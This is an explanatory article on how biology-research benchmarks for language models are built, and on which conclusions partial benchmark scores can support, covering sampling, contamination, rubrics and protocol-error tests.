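# Testing language models on biology research tasks, and whether results on part of a benchmark generalise

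## What does it mean to test a language model on biology research, and what can a score show?

A biology benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions and tasks, each with a rule for marking the answer. Researchers use it to measure how well a model can do the work of a biologist. A language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a prompt. Developers, scientists and governments use the scores to compare models and to judge how much a model would help both honest and dangerous users in a laboratory. A published score often covers only part of a benchmark, such as the questions about laboratory procedures or a few dozen hand-picked items. How far a reader can generalise from such a score to untested work depends on how the items were chosen and what the reader wants to conclude.

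### Some biology

A protocol is a set of written instructions for a laboratory procedure. It lists the steps, the reagents (the chemicals and biological materials used) and the conditions, such as temperature and time. A small error in a protocol, such as listing 42 °C instead of the correct 37 °C for incubating cells, may cause the experiment to fail, and the person running it may find out only days later.

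DNA is a long chain molecule built from four units, which biologists write as A, C, G and T. A DNA sequence is the order of those letters. A language model can take the sequence as input because it is plain text, but a gene often has a thousand letters or more, and a single wrong letter can spoil a design.

The polymerase chain reaction (PCR) copies one chosen stretch of DNA millions of times. Primers are short pieces of DNA, often about twenty letters long, that bind at the two ends of the stretch and give the copying a place to start. Many pairs of primers will work for the same stretch, so a request to design primers has no single right answer.

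Molecular cloning means putting a piece of DNA into a carrier, usually a small ring of DNA called a plasmid, which bacteria then copy as they multiply. The biologist has to pick enzymes that cut the DNA in the right places, join the ends and check that the finished plasmid has the intended sequence. Bioinformatics means using computers to analyse biological data. A researcher might write code that compares measurements of gene activity from treated and untreated cells to find which genes differ.

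### Items, harnesses and agents

An item is one question or task in a benchmark, together with its marking rule. A task family is a group of items that test one kind of work, such as protocol troubleshooting or sequence analysis. The score is usually the share of items that the model gets right. Evaluators often put the same item to a model several times because its answer can change between attempts. In its glossary, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reserves the word "trial" for a single attempt. The guide is from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies.

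Testing a language model requires software, called a harness, that gives the model the test items and instructions and records its responses. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, includes supplying instructions and tools among the harness's jobs. A language model becomes an agent when it has tools and is allowed to work in several steps, so that it can search the web, run code, look at the result and decide what to do next. This makes enough difference that *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of more than 1,900 biology tasks, reports each model's results both with and without web search and code execution. A score of 60% therefore describes how a model performed in a particular harness.

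Testing what a model knows about biology is also different from testing whether it can do research. A model can simply recall that the enzyme EcoRI cuts DNA at the letters GAATTC. Planning a cloning experiment, with every reagent and step specified, takes many such facts and the skill to combine them without error. Laurent and colleagues say that most earlier science benchmarks tested rote knowledge, and they built theirs around tasks that biologists do routinely: finding a result in a paper, looking up a database entry, spotting the mistake in a protocol, handling sequences, and planning a cloning experiment.

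The two are hard to separate. A model may answer a research-style question by recalling a paper from its training, so the same team asked its database questions about obscure entries. One task can also require several abilities. For questions about scientific figures, the team gave models the figure alone, the full paper, or only the question, and in the last case the model had to find the paper first. Scores were highest with the figure alone, lower with the full paper, and lowest with only the question. A model that reads a figure well when given it may still do poorly when it has to find the figure itself, as a researcher would.

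### Parts of a benchmark

People report results on part of a benchmark for reasons that include cost, secrecy and an interest in one kind of work. Four kinds of subset are common.

- **A task family.** LABBench2 has 125 items on protocol troubleshooting, under the name ProtocolQA2. A developer who cares about laboratory assistance might run those and nothing else.
- **A random sample.** An evaluator short of money could number all the LABBench2 items and draw 200 by lot. Every family would then turn up roughly in proportion to its size.
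- **A private split.** Here the evaluator withholds the items or their answers so that they cannot leak into training data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) goes further in a programme that it announced in July 2026. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, it tests models on whole datasets that developers cannot see, and genomics, the study of complete sets of DNA, is among the first fields.
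- **A curated selection.** People, or a filter that they wrote, decide which items stay. For a LABBench2 family about why experts excluded a study from a medical review, Laurent and colleagues inspected the final items by hand to make sure that a specialist could answer each one from the research question and the study's design.

These kinds of subset overlap, since a task family can be both private and curated, but they support different conclusions. A random sample represents the benchmark it came from. A task family represents, at best, other work of the same kind. A curated selection represents whatever the curators were looking for, which may be hard to state exactly.

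### From a score to a claim

Psychologists and educational researchers have argued for decades about what a test score entitles anyone to say. One influential answer is the argument-based account of validity, which Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, set out for tests of people. On this view validity belongs to a conclusion that somebody draws from a score. A benchmark taken by itself is neither valid nor invalid. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, which they revised in 2026, carry the account over to machine learning and write its core as one line:

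M(F) ∧ A → I

The inference I follows from the measured scores M(F) of a set of models F, together with a set of additional assumptions A. If an assumption fails, the scores still correctly record what happened on the test items, but the inference no longer follows from them.

The most modest conclusion is the generalisation inference, the step from the tested items to further items of the same kind. Give each answer a 1 if it is right and a 0 if it is wrong. The score on n items is then the plain average, (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n. What people usually want to know is the expected score, E[s], the average that the model would reach over the whole population of items from which those n came. (Freiesleben and Zezulka work with errors instead of right answers, which changes nothing in the argument.) Three conditions together are enough to carry a reader from the average to the expected score:

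1. The test data are independent of the model. Nobody may have trained the model on them, for example.
2. The items are independent draws from one and the same distribution.
3. There are enough items for the average to lie close to the expected score.

When these conditions hold, the law of large numbers guarantees that the average approaches the expected score as n grows, and statisticians can bound the gap for any given n. Weaker conditions are sometimes enough. The items can be a random sample from a fixed pool instead of draws from an idealised distribution, and a little dependence between the model and the test data widens the margin of error but need not invalidate the inference.

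NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, using "benchmark accuracy" for performance on the fixed set of questions and "generalized accuracy" for performance across the wider set of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because the benchmark questions are only a sample of that wider set. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the benchmark even when there is only weak evidence that they differ on similar questions.

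Nobody can test directly whether items are independent draws from one distribution, and the answer depends largely on what "the same kind" of item means. For example, Laurent and colleagues wrote 20 templates for LABBench2's sequence questions and expanded each into 20 variants with different sequences or data. These 400 items are good evidence about further variants of the same templates, but much weaker evidence about a new template, closer to what 20 items would give than 400.

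The extrapolation inference goes from performance on one kind of task to performance on a different kind, say from protocol questions to cloning plans. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe it as a step from one benchmark to other relevant benchmarks. It requires that scores stay similar across the related problems and data, and that a score under one marking scheme is informative about scores under others. Only experiments can show whether these conditions hold. Their main case is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that dominated image recognition research for years. When a team rebuilt it using the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but the order of the models stayed the same. Other replacement datasets gave a similar result. For image recognition, then, rankings of models generalise well to new datasets but accuracy figures do not. The ImageNet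 results can't show whether biology tasks behave in the same way.

The last inference, conceptualisation, goes from performance on benchmarks to the task that people have in mind when they use a word like "troubleshooting". The items must capture what is essential to that task, the data must cover its range, and the marking must reflect what counts as success. Support for this inference comes mostly from argument about meaning. ImageNet's marking rule shows how the inference can fail. It accepted a prediction if any of the model's five guesses matched the label, so a model could get full marks for a picture of a miniature schnauzer even if its other four guesses were a tiger, a pirate, a shovel and a fan. A protocol benchmark would have the same flaw if it accepted any long list of possible faults that included the true one. The prompts in ProtocolQA2 prevent this by telling the model to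 name a single important error.

### An invented example

Suppose a model answers 100 of 125 protocol questions correctly, a score of 80%, and its developer announces that the model can "troubleshoot experiments". Suppose also that the questions resemble those of ProtocolQA2, for which experts take a real protocol, introduce an error that would clearly spoil the result, describe the bad result and ask what caused it. Kane's procedure, in Freiesleben and Zezulka's version, has four steps.

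The developer must first define the inference it is making. "Troubleshoot experiments" could mean that the model will do about as well on more questions of the same kind (generalisation). It could mean that the model also finds other kinds of faults, such as a contaminated reagent or a misread gel image (extrapolation). Most readers will take it to mean that the model can do what an experienced colleague does when an experiment fails (conceptualisation), and the announcement as worded relies on all three inferences.

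Generalisation requires that the model has not seen the items, that the items are roughly independent draws from the population of such questions, and that 125 items are enough. Extrapolation requires that the model performs about as well when the fault lies outside the written text. The conceptual step requires that finding a planted error fairly represents troubleshooting.

The developer then gathers evidence for and against each condition, and the three claims begin to differ in how well they are supported. The sample size is tolerable, since chance alone leaves a margin of roughly seven points either way. It is less clear whether the sample is independent of the model. Laurent and colleagues took protocols partly from public collections and partly from their own experts, some of whose protocols had never been published. A model trained on the public originals could detect the altered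 temperature because it differs from the original, but it could not do this with an unpublished protocol. A sensible check is to score the published and unpublished protocols separately, and a large gap between the scores would count against the claim. Several questions written around one protocol would also weaken the sample, because the model is likely to get them all right or all wrong.

The developer has no evidence for extrapolation, because the test contained only one kind of task, and there is evidence against the conceptual step. In the test, it is given that the protocol contains an error and that one change explains the result. In a real laboratory, the written protocol may be perfect and the freezer may have failed overnight. There may be two faults, or there may be none and the run was just unlucky. An experienced colleague would often propose a further experiment to tell these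 possibilities apart, but none of the 125 questions gives credit for that. Laurent and colleagues list laboratory execution, unclear goals and work that takes days or weeks among the things that LABBench2 simplifies.

The last step is to narrow the claim until the evidence supports it. For example, the evidence would support a claim that this model, in this harness, names the error about four times in five when given a written protocol of this type with one planted error and a description of the bad result. To make the larger claim again, the developer has to repeat the procedure with new data, chosen to fill the gaps in the evidence.

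### Two difficulties with the account

More questions of the same sort would not have been enough to support the larger claim. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains why with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald seen so far fits the hypothesis that emeralds are green, but also the hypothesis that they are "grue", meaning green if first examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. The two hypotheses differ only about emeralds first examined from that date on. Similarly, the 100 correct answers fit the description "troubleshoots experiments", but they also fit "finds planted errors in written protocols" and "notices numbers that are unusual for a protocol of this type". These descriptions imply the same answers on every item in the test but different performance in the laboratory. Another thousand items made the same way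 might not separate any of them, whereas twenty items of a deliberately different sort might.

Reynolds's main concern is with combining studies. Suppose a second study found that biologists rescue failed experiments faster when they work with an assistant that can search the literature. That finding and the 80% benchmark result would not together show that the benchmark predicts help at the bench. The benchmark tested a model alone, while the study tested a model with search and a human, on different problems and with a different measure of success. Both results can be sound even if neither provides a premise for the other. Kane had warned that an argument is only as strong as its weakest step, and Reynolds points out that this assumes each step supports the next. The remedy is to compare the system, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period each time one result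 is combined with another. Reynolds accepts that Kane's account already allows for this, so the point is better read as a correction to practice than as a refutation of the account.

Freiesleben (2026) advocates Kane's approach but has a different worry about it. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* argues that the approach gives a lot of guidance on how to defend a conclusion but rather little on what an ability such as reasoning is. Freiesleben proposes adding a nomological network, a map of how the ability should relate to narrower tasks and to other abilities, which researchers can check against the pattern of scores across many tests. The objection weakens the claim that "the model can troubleshoot", since two biologists might well disagree about what that includes. It hardly affects the narrower claim about planted errors, because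 its meaning is clear from how the items were made.

### What benchmark builders do in practice

Builders of benchmarks do not routinely meet these conditions. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined benchmarks for construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability that its makers say it measures. The researchers began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They narrowed these to 2,189 by keyword and then to 522 with a small language model, and had 29 experts read those. That left 445 articles that each introduced a new benchmark or substantially revised an old one, and almost all of them had at least one weakness.

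The sampling figures are the most relevant to generalisation. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling for any of their items, and 7.0% used it exclusively. Another 12.3% used only datasets that were already available. Bean and colleagues illustrate the risk with questions from a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on those questions would not predict its performance with larger numbers. Builders also rarely checked whether they had enough items to tell models apart, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

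Most of the articles (78.2%) defined the ability they set out to measure, but experts dispute 47.8% of those definitions. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Of the articles, 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and 32.4% compared models with a human baseline, the score of people on the same items.

Bean and colleagues draw eight recommendations from this, several of which closely match the conditions above. They want builders to define the ability being tested and measure its parts separately, sample items to represent the whole range of the task, keep some items back in case the public ones leak into training data, and report uncertainty. They also ask for an analysis of models' errors. If a model fails protocol questions because it formats its answers badly, the score partly measures formatting.

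The percentages need some caution because reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 articles that two of them coded (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). The review also leaves out benchmarks published in specialist journals and those that companies release without formal peer review, such as LABBench2, a preprint from Edison Scientific. A good deal of biology testing falls into these two groups. The review is therefore better evidence about common practice in the wider field than about any particular biology benchmark, and readers still have to examine each benchmark's items and marking rules.

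## How are benchmarks of biology research skills built?

Benchmark builders need tasks that resemble research and have answers somebody can check, but it is hard to get both. Research questions often have several acceptable answers or no known answer yet, and questions with one short, certain answer usually cover only a small part of the work. Builders have tried to solve this in at least six ways, each drawing tasks from a different source: papers, templates, experts' experience, finished analyses, data with a known answer, or the requests that scientists send to an AI system. The source matters for generalisation because a score indicates, at best, how well a model would do on other tasks from the same source.

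### Questions that experts write from sources

*LAB-Bench* (Rodriques, 2024) presents 2,457 multiple-choice questions in eight categories from FutureHouse, an organisation that aims to automate scientific research. Seven categories cover papers, supplementary files, databases, figures, tables, sequences and protocols. The eighth is a set of 41 harder cloning problems. FutureHouse used multiple choice because it did not yet trust models to mark free text. This made marking exact, but Rodriques acknowledged that a model could sometimes beat chance by ruling out unlikely options.

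The categories differ greatly in size. FutureHouse published about 80% of the questions. Of these, Inspect Evals' *LAB-Bench*, a guide to running the test from a public library of evaluations, lists 600 on sequences and 520 on databases, but only 108 on protocols and 33 on cloning. Sequences and databases make up 57% of the 1,967 public questions. A model that went from failing every protocol question to passing every one would raise its average across all public questions by less than six percentage points. These proportions may not reflect how biologists divide their time, so an overall score is hard to interpret without the scores for each category.

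Laurent and colleagues built LABBench2, the 2026 successor to LAB-Bench, by replacing multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones and adding sets of questions on patents, clinical trials and the quality of sources.

| Family | What the model has to do | Items |
|---|---|---|
| LitQA3 | Find a paper and answer from its full text | 168 |
| PatentQA | Find a patent and answer from it | 121 |
| TrialQA | Find a clinical trial and answer from its record | 120 |
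| SourceQuality | Explain why experts excluded a study from a review | 150 |
| SuppQA2 | Find information in a paper's supplementary files | 125 |
| FigQA2 | Read a figure, in three modes | 303 (3 × 101) |
| TableQA2 | Read a table, in three modes | 300 (3 × 100) |
| DbQA2 | Look up an entry in a biological database | 86 |
| SeqQA2 | Analyse or design a DNA or protein sequence | 400 |
| ProtocolQA2 | Find the error in a protocol | 125 |
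| CloningQA | Plan a complete cloning experiment | 14 |
| Total | | 1,912 |

The total counts each figure or table question three times, once for each mode, so there are about 1,510 different questions. One mode supplies only the figure or table, another supplies the whole paper, and the third supplies only the question. Comparing results across the modes separates the difficulty of reading a figure from the difficulty of finding it, but a model's three answers to the same question are not independent. The total has also changed between versions. Laurent and colleagues counted 1,892 tasks when they announced the benchmark in February 2026.

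Contracted biologists with a PhD, or working towards one, wrote most of the literature questions. They received papers, figures or tables to work from and could add papers of their own. The main rule was that only the intended source should contain the answer, so a question about a figure had to be unanswerable from the paper's text. The writers also had to avoid questions whose answer another source contradicted. Reviewers then checked the answers and made sure that each retrieval question gave enough detail to identify its source.

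These rules make the answers checkable, but they also restrict the questions to details that appear in one place. They exclude tasks such as reading ten papers that partly disagree and deciding whether an effect is real. A literature score from LABBench2 therefore measures how well a model finds details in a single source, on the kinds of questions these experts thought worth asking. It is a much weaker measure of how well the model weighs a body of evidence.

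Two of the families rely less on what question writers happen to think of. For DbQA2, Laurent and colleagues used a language model to identify the databases used in 1,000 recent papers on bioRxiv, where biologists post papers before peer review. Staff edited the top of the resulting list and added sources they considered important, which gave 43 sources for 86 questions. The choice of databases therefore partly reflects what biologists use, but the choice of entries does not, because the writers deliberately looked for obscure ones. For SourceQuality, the team took 100 published systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a medical question and give reasons for leaving some out. The reviewers' reasons serve as the answers, so nobody had to invent them for the test.

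### Templates filled by a program

Writing questions by hand is slow, but sequence questions are regular enough for a program to generate them from templates. For SeqQA2, a biologist at Edison Scientific, the company behind LABBench2, wrote each of the 20 templates, and a program filled them with real genes or designed sequences.

In primer design, for example, many answers can be right, so Laurent and colleagues wrote a verifier function, a program that tests the model's answer. It simulates the PCR with the proposed primers to find where they would bind and which stretch of DNA they would copy. A model can therefore pass with primers that the biologist hadn't thought of.

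This method makes exact marking easy, and the builder can produce new items whenever the old ones leak. Its weakness is coverage, because the 400 items are all variants of the same 20 templates. Laurent and colleagues found that scores varied widely between templates, with primer design among the hardest and the scoring of sequence alignments among the easier ones. The overall score could have been quite different if the biologist had chosen 20 other kinds of task, however many sequences the program added. New sequences also do not help if a developer trains a model on the templates themselves, because the model would then do well on every new variant without necessarily being better at other sequence work.

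### Open research tasks with a rubric

Much of a scientist's work ends in a recommendation or a plan, which can't be marked using an answer key or a simulated PCR. *LifeSciBench*, by Liu, Ho and colleagues, therefore pairs each task with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for the answer. The team, from OpenAI and the company Tacit Labs, first asked practising scientists which kinds of work they did most often. They grouped the replies into seven workflows, including analysing data, designing experiments, troubleshooting and explaining results to a particular audience. Then 173 scientists, each with a PhD and at least two years in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry, wrote 750 tasks. Just over half come with files such as images, spreadsheets or sequences.

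In one task, the model receives measurements of gene activity from many spots across a slice of cervical tumour. It has to sort the spots into four clusters, name the main cell type in each, and recommend the one or two most promising targeted therapies for the patient, with statistics for the recommended targets. The rubric gives 10 points for recognising that two clusters are tumour, 10 for noticing that no cluster consists of immune cells, and 5 each for recommending the proteins NECTIN4 and HER3 as targets. Other criteria bring the total to 76 points. The full benchmark has 19,020 such criteria, about 25 per task.

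A rubric rewards partial progress and allows for different wordings of an answer, but it also contains its writer's own expectations, which can differ from the request. In the tumour task, the prompt asks for one or two therapies, but the rubric also gives credit for naming three further targets and reporting statistics on one of them. A model that recommended NECTIN4 and HER3, the rubric's preferred targets, and kept to the request would lose 15 of the 76 points. Reviewers had checked every task for rubric criteria that went beyond the question, but these criteria remained.

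Each LifeSciBench task went through at least two rounds of expert review, and needed either a verifiable answer or agreement among at least 90% of the experts. Afterwards 453 other scientists rated the tasks, and 98.3% agreed that they reflected realistic life-science work. This is good evidence that the individual tasks are realistic, but nobody asked the raters whether the 750 tasks together are a fair sample. The review process skewed the sample, because reviewers rejected simple lookups, which take up a lot of a scientist's day, and the agreement rule removed questions that divide experts, which are common in research. LifeSciBench therefore represents fairly demanding tasks that industry scientists would set for a colleague and could agree how to mark. It also simplifies how people work with a model, because the model gets one message, gives one reply and can't ask what the user meant.

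### Analyses that researchers have already done

Realistic tasks can also be built from finished analyses. In *Announcing BixBench*, Rodriques, Mitchener and colleagues (2025) collected 53 complete analyses from bioinformaticians found through professional networks, research institutions and researchers who had published relevant papers. Each analysis came as a "capsule" with a hypothesis, the input data and the analyst's code. A language model drafted questions from each analysis, and analysts approved, edited or rejected each draft. A model then removed duplicates, leaving 296 questions, with three to eight per capsule.

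The agent gets the data and must write and run code to answer the questions. The data and hypotheses are real, and the answer key takes little work to produce because the original analyst has already run the code. But the key records what one analyst found after a series of choices, such as which samples to discard and which statistical test to use. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) argues that these choices are subjective and that small differences in them can reverse a conclusion when biological data is noisy. A competent agent can therefore be marked wrong for reaching a different conclusion from the analyst. Questions from the same capsule are also not independent, because they all rely on the same data.

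*BixBench3*, the successor by Koch, Wassie and colleagues (2026), replaces short questions with whole studies. Agents must rebuild 138 results, such as tables of gene activity, from the raw data of 20 published studies. One study concerns how losing a gene called *TCER-1* changes the small RNA molecules and the activity of other genes in *C. elegans*, a small worm. The agent has to process two kinds of sequencing data separately and then combine them to find coordinated changes. A program compares each file the agent produces with the corresponding file from the original study.

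To make that comparison fair, Koch and colleagues specify in the prompt which tools, settings and filtering rules the original researchers used. Otherwise, an agent that chose another valid method could produce different numbers and fail. The benchmark therefore tests whether an agent can carry out a long analysis that somebody else has planned, not whether it would have planned a good one. The answer key also includes any mistakes the original researchers made.

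Koch and colleagues describe in unusual detail how they selected studies for their benchmark. Each study needed public raw data and at least four published result files, and its analysis had to run on one machine with 32 processors within 24 hours. AI agents screened the papers in a six-stage process and assembled candidate tasks for people to review. The team then compared the fields of the 20 selected studies with those of 500 papers drawn at random from bioRxiv. The mix of fields was broadly similar, though drug discovery was overrepresented. With only 20 studies the match is rough, and the tasks may still be unrepresentative in ways other than subject matter. Sixteen of the 20 involve measurements of RNA and just two involve measurements of proteins, and the criteria excluded studies with private data or very heavy computation. Published studies are also mostly ones in which the experiment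 produced usable data.

### Answers known from the data or from a simulation

Answers taken from finished analyses depend on the analyst, but a builder can instead ask about facts that do not. Anthropic did this in BioMysteryBench, which has 99 questions on real data. Experts found datasets and asked about facts that the experiment or a separate test had already established. For example, a researcher switches off one gene in some cells, then measures the activity of all genes in these cells and in untreated ones. The agent receives the measurements and has to identify the gene that the researcher switched off. In another question, it has to name the virus that infected a patient, which a PCR test had confirmed.

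The agent can use any method, because only the final answer is graded. Since the correct answer comes from the experiment, questions can be too hard for any human expert. Anthropic found 23 questions that nobody on its expert panel solved. Each question writer had to submit a code notebook showing that the data contain the signal, but this is easier for someone who already knows the answer. The notebook does not prove that anyone could find the answer from scratch, so a question that nobody solves may be very hard or impossible.

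BioMysteryBench tests agents on puzzles about real data whose answers can be confirmed independently. A drawback of this design is that many of the questions reverse the usual direction of research. For example, an agent may have to name the gene that a scientist switched off, when the scientist already knows which gene it was and would rather learn what it does. Some questions do match real tasks, such as working out from DNA which samples are a child's parents, which can catch mislabelled tubes. Solving these puzzles requires many data analysis skills, but it is an extrapolation to conclude that an agent could also answer questions about mechanism or cause.

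Simulation gives the builder full control, since the builder writes the rules that generate the data. Duan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scientific Capabilities of Language Models with a Systems Biology Dry Lab*, used it to test something that fixed datasets cannot, which is whether an agent can design experiments. Their benchmark, SciGym, relies on published mathematical models of living systems. A simple example is an enzyme E that binds a substance S, forms a complex ES and releases a product P:

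E + S ⇌ ES → E + P

Each reaction has a rate, and the rates determine how every concentration changes over time. For the complex, with [X] for the concentration of X and the k's for rate constants,

d[ES]/dt = k_on[E][S] − k_off[ES] − k_cat[ES]

The three terms are, in order, the rates at which the complex forms, falls apart and turns into product. SciGym hides the reactions but gives the agent the list of substances. The agent chooses starting concentrations, a simulator returns the resulting curves, and the agent analyses them in code and decides what to try next. After at most 20 rounds, it submits the reactions it believes are in the network. Each experiment costs almost nothing, and the true network is known exactly.

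Duan and colleagues started from 1,096 models in BioModels, a public collection. They removed models that had no reactions or no substances, and those that would not run. They also removed models with extra rules, which could give away the hidden reactions, and models with triggered events, on which agents often got stuck. This left 350, and they tested language models on only the 137 with fewer than ten reactions. Even within this group, performance was worse on larger reaction networks, so the scores are a poor guide to performance on the other 213, some of which have hundreds of reactions. Anthropic adds that nobody knows how closely success in a simulated laboratory corresponds to success with real data.

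Li and Ho (2026) simulate the data in *GeneBench-Pro* for a different reason. This OpenAI benchmark has 129 problems, mostly in genetics, that each take between 3 and 13 dependent decisions to solve. They argue that in real data, each decision may have a defensible alternative that the benchmark's designer overlooked. If a competent analyst takes such an alternative with probability q at each of k steps, independently, and any one of them changes the final answer, then a share (1 − q)^k of competent analyses will match the answer key. With q = 0.1 and k = 6, the median number of decisions in GeneBench-Pro, that share is only about 53%. A benchmark of long problems on real data can therefore look difficult partly because competent analyses are marked wrong.

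One of the problems shows how they avoid this. It concerns an invented gene, DRX1, that causes disease in a child only if both parents carry a faulty copy. A person of African ancestry has had a negative test, and the agent has to estimate the remaining risk for a child:

risk = P(person is a carrier despite the negative test) × P(partner is a carrier) × 1/4

The agent must first separate true carriers from misleading signals in the raw test data, then estimate from control samples how often the test misses carriers in each ancestry group, and finally work out the carrier rate among all potential partners. The correct risk is 0.00277, about 1 in 360. An agent that uses only tested partners gets a different figure, because tested partners are not typical of the whole group. Li and Ho try tempting shortcuts like this one and check that each gives a clearly wrong number, and that reasonable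 variations on the correct method do not.

The simulated problems still needed outside checks. Eleven experts examined 84 candidate problems and found ambiguous questions and errors in the reference solutions, including one solution that implemented its statistical method incorrectly. Li and Ho fixed most of the faulty problems and withdrew two, but 47 of the 129 problems have had no external review. The problems represent analyses in which the data support exactly one defensible answer, which is often not the case with real datasets.

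### Requests from live users

*K-Bench* uses real requests that people sent to an online agent for scientists, run by the company K-Dense. From about 18,000 logged user sessions, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) drew 200 at random and kept the first message of each, word for word, with any attached files. They then gave the messages to nine models. They dropped 22 requests that at least one model refused on safety grounds, so that every model faced the same tasks. Of the 178 requests that remained, 59 were in the life sciences and another 59 in clinical and health research.

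The random draw comes closest of the methods here to meeting the sampling condition for generalising. It also has a definite population, which is the first messages to this agent that none of the nine models refused. Biologists elsewhere may ask for other things, and Brueckner and colleagues say that the traffic is "not a random sample of science". Leaving out refused messages matters more for biology than for most subjects, because safety filters may block legitimate work on viruses or toxins.

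Real requests are often vague and come without answers. Brueckner and colleagues therefore use three language models as judges to score every result on one general rubric. No human scientist marked any of the runs. The tasks are realistic, but the check on whether an answer is right is much weaker. The benchmark also leaves out the rest of each conversation, in which a user might have corrected a misunderstanding.

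### Keeping the items out of training data

The first condition for generalisation is that the test data are independent of the model. Contamination, which occurs when a model's training data include test questions or answers, violates this condition. To guard against it, FutureHouse kept 20% of the LAB-Bench questions private. If the public and private questions are equally difficult, a model that has memorised the public ones should do noticeably better on them than on the private ones.

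The fewer questions there are, the larger the gap between public and private scores must be to suggest contamination. If a model scores around 50% and the items are independent, chance alone can produce a gap of about five points between the 1,967 public questions and the roughly 490 private ones. For the cloning problems, of which 33 are public and 8 private, chance can produce a gap of nearly 40 points. A private split can therefore be large enough to reveal contamination of the whole benchmark but too small to reveal it in one family of questions.

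The parts also have to be comparable, which random assignment would ensure. Li and Ho released 10 of their problems, gave 50 to Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, and kept the other 69. They did not divide the problems at random, and most models did worse on the firm's 50 than on the full set. Since very few of the problems are public, the most likely explanation is that those 50 are harder. Comparing one model's score on the 50 with another's score on all 129 would therefore be misleading. An advantage of the split is that someone other than OpenAI, whose models are among those tested, can run part of the benchmark.

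A private split is of limited help when the sources are already public. SciGym replaces the names of substances with random codes and shuffles the parts of each model, so that an agent cannot simply recognise a published network. In BixBench3, a language model screens the agent's requests for web access and blocks the original paper and its processed data. This screening does not address papers that a model read during training, but 16 of the 20 sources listed on Edison Scientific's *BixBench3* download page are preprints from June 2025 or later, which models trained on older text will not have read. This protection will weaken as developers train new models on more recent text.

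Keeping benchmark items private also has drawbacks. K-Bench's items are private because they are users' own messages and files, so no outside group can run a new model on them. Brueckner and colleagues plan to release the scores and analysis code, which will let other scientists check the calculations, but those scientists will not be able to read the requests and judge how closely they resemble their own work.

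## How is reasoning about laboratory protocols tested?

Benchmarks of protocol reasoning differ mainly in where the problem comes from. Many builders deliberately introduce errors into a working protocol so that they know the answer for certain. Others ask the model for a complete plan and test it in a simulator. The design closest to daily laboratory work starts from changes that scientists made to published protocols for their own experiments.

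### Planted errors

An ordinary PCR shows how a planted error works. A machine heats the DNA to separate its two strands, cools it so that the primers can bind (the annealing step), lets an enzyme build the copies, and repeats the cycle about thirty times. The best annealing temperature depends on the primers. A rough rule estimates the temperature at which a primer comes off its target by adding 2 °C for every A or T and 4 °C for every G or C. For a primer with ten of each kind, this gives

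2 × 10 + 4 × 10 = 60 °C

and a protocol might set the annealing step 5 °C lower, at 55 °C.

Suppose an expert changes the annealing temperature from 55 °C to 72 °C. The primers now hardly bind, so the enzyme has almost nothing to extend. The model receives the altered protocol and a report that no band appeared on the gel, the slab of jelly biologists use to check whether a PCR has produced DNA of the right size. It has to say what to change, and the correct answer is to lower the annealing temperature to about 55 °C. A model earns full marks whether it calculates this from the primer sequences, recalls the published protocol, or identifies 72 °C as unusual for this step.

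ProtocolQA, the protocol category of LAB-Bench, asks how to fix a flawed protocol and gives a list of possible fixes to choose from. OpenAI made the test harder by removing the options from 108 questions, so that the model has to propose the fix itself. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience had a median score of 42% on this version, and that their consensus scored 54%. *LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that people scored 79% on the multiple-choice version. The gap is large, but different people took the two versions, so it is only a rough measure of how much the options help.

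The multiple-choice questions are no longer very hard for the best models. On the 108 public questions, Li and colleagues list scores of 53% for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and 83% for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 2026. The newer model got about four more questions right than people did, which is too small a difference to show that it is better.

BioLP-bench (Ivanov, 2024) also places one critical mistake in each protocol. According to *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), the model has to identify the step responsible for the failure. In the PCR example, pointing to the annealing step would be enough.

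In ProtocolQA2, the LABBench2 version, the model still has to find a planted error, but Laurent and colleagues chose longer and more complex protocols for its 125 tasks. In some tasks the model must find the error in the protocol's published form, such as a PDF. Every error must clearly spoil the result, which makes the answers easier to defend. This requirement excludes errors that only lower the yield by a third or spoil one run in four, which can be much harder to trace in a laboratory.

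Li and colleagues planted 2,000 errors of four kinds, 500 of each, in protocols from public sources. Models received the flawed protocol without any suggested fixes, and had to name the kind of error and repair it. Two language models scored each repair from 0 to 2, and the team converted the scores to a scale of 0 to 100. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average score among the models that the team prompted directly.

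| Planted error | Example | Claude Opus 5 named the kind | Repair score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced value or reagent | Incubate at 4 °C instead of 37 °C | 79.4% | 61.2 |
| Deleted step | No step to stop a labelling reaction before washing the cells | 78.4% | 38.9 |
| Mismatch between steps | Prepare one number of samples, then use reagents for another | 54.4% | 56.2 |
| Vague instruction | "An appropriate amount of buffer" instead of 500 µL | 47.4% | 25.3 |

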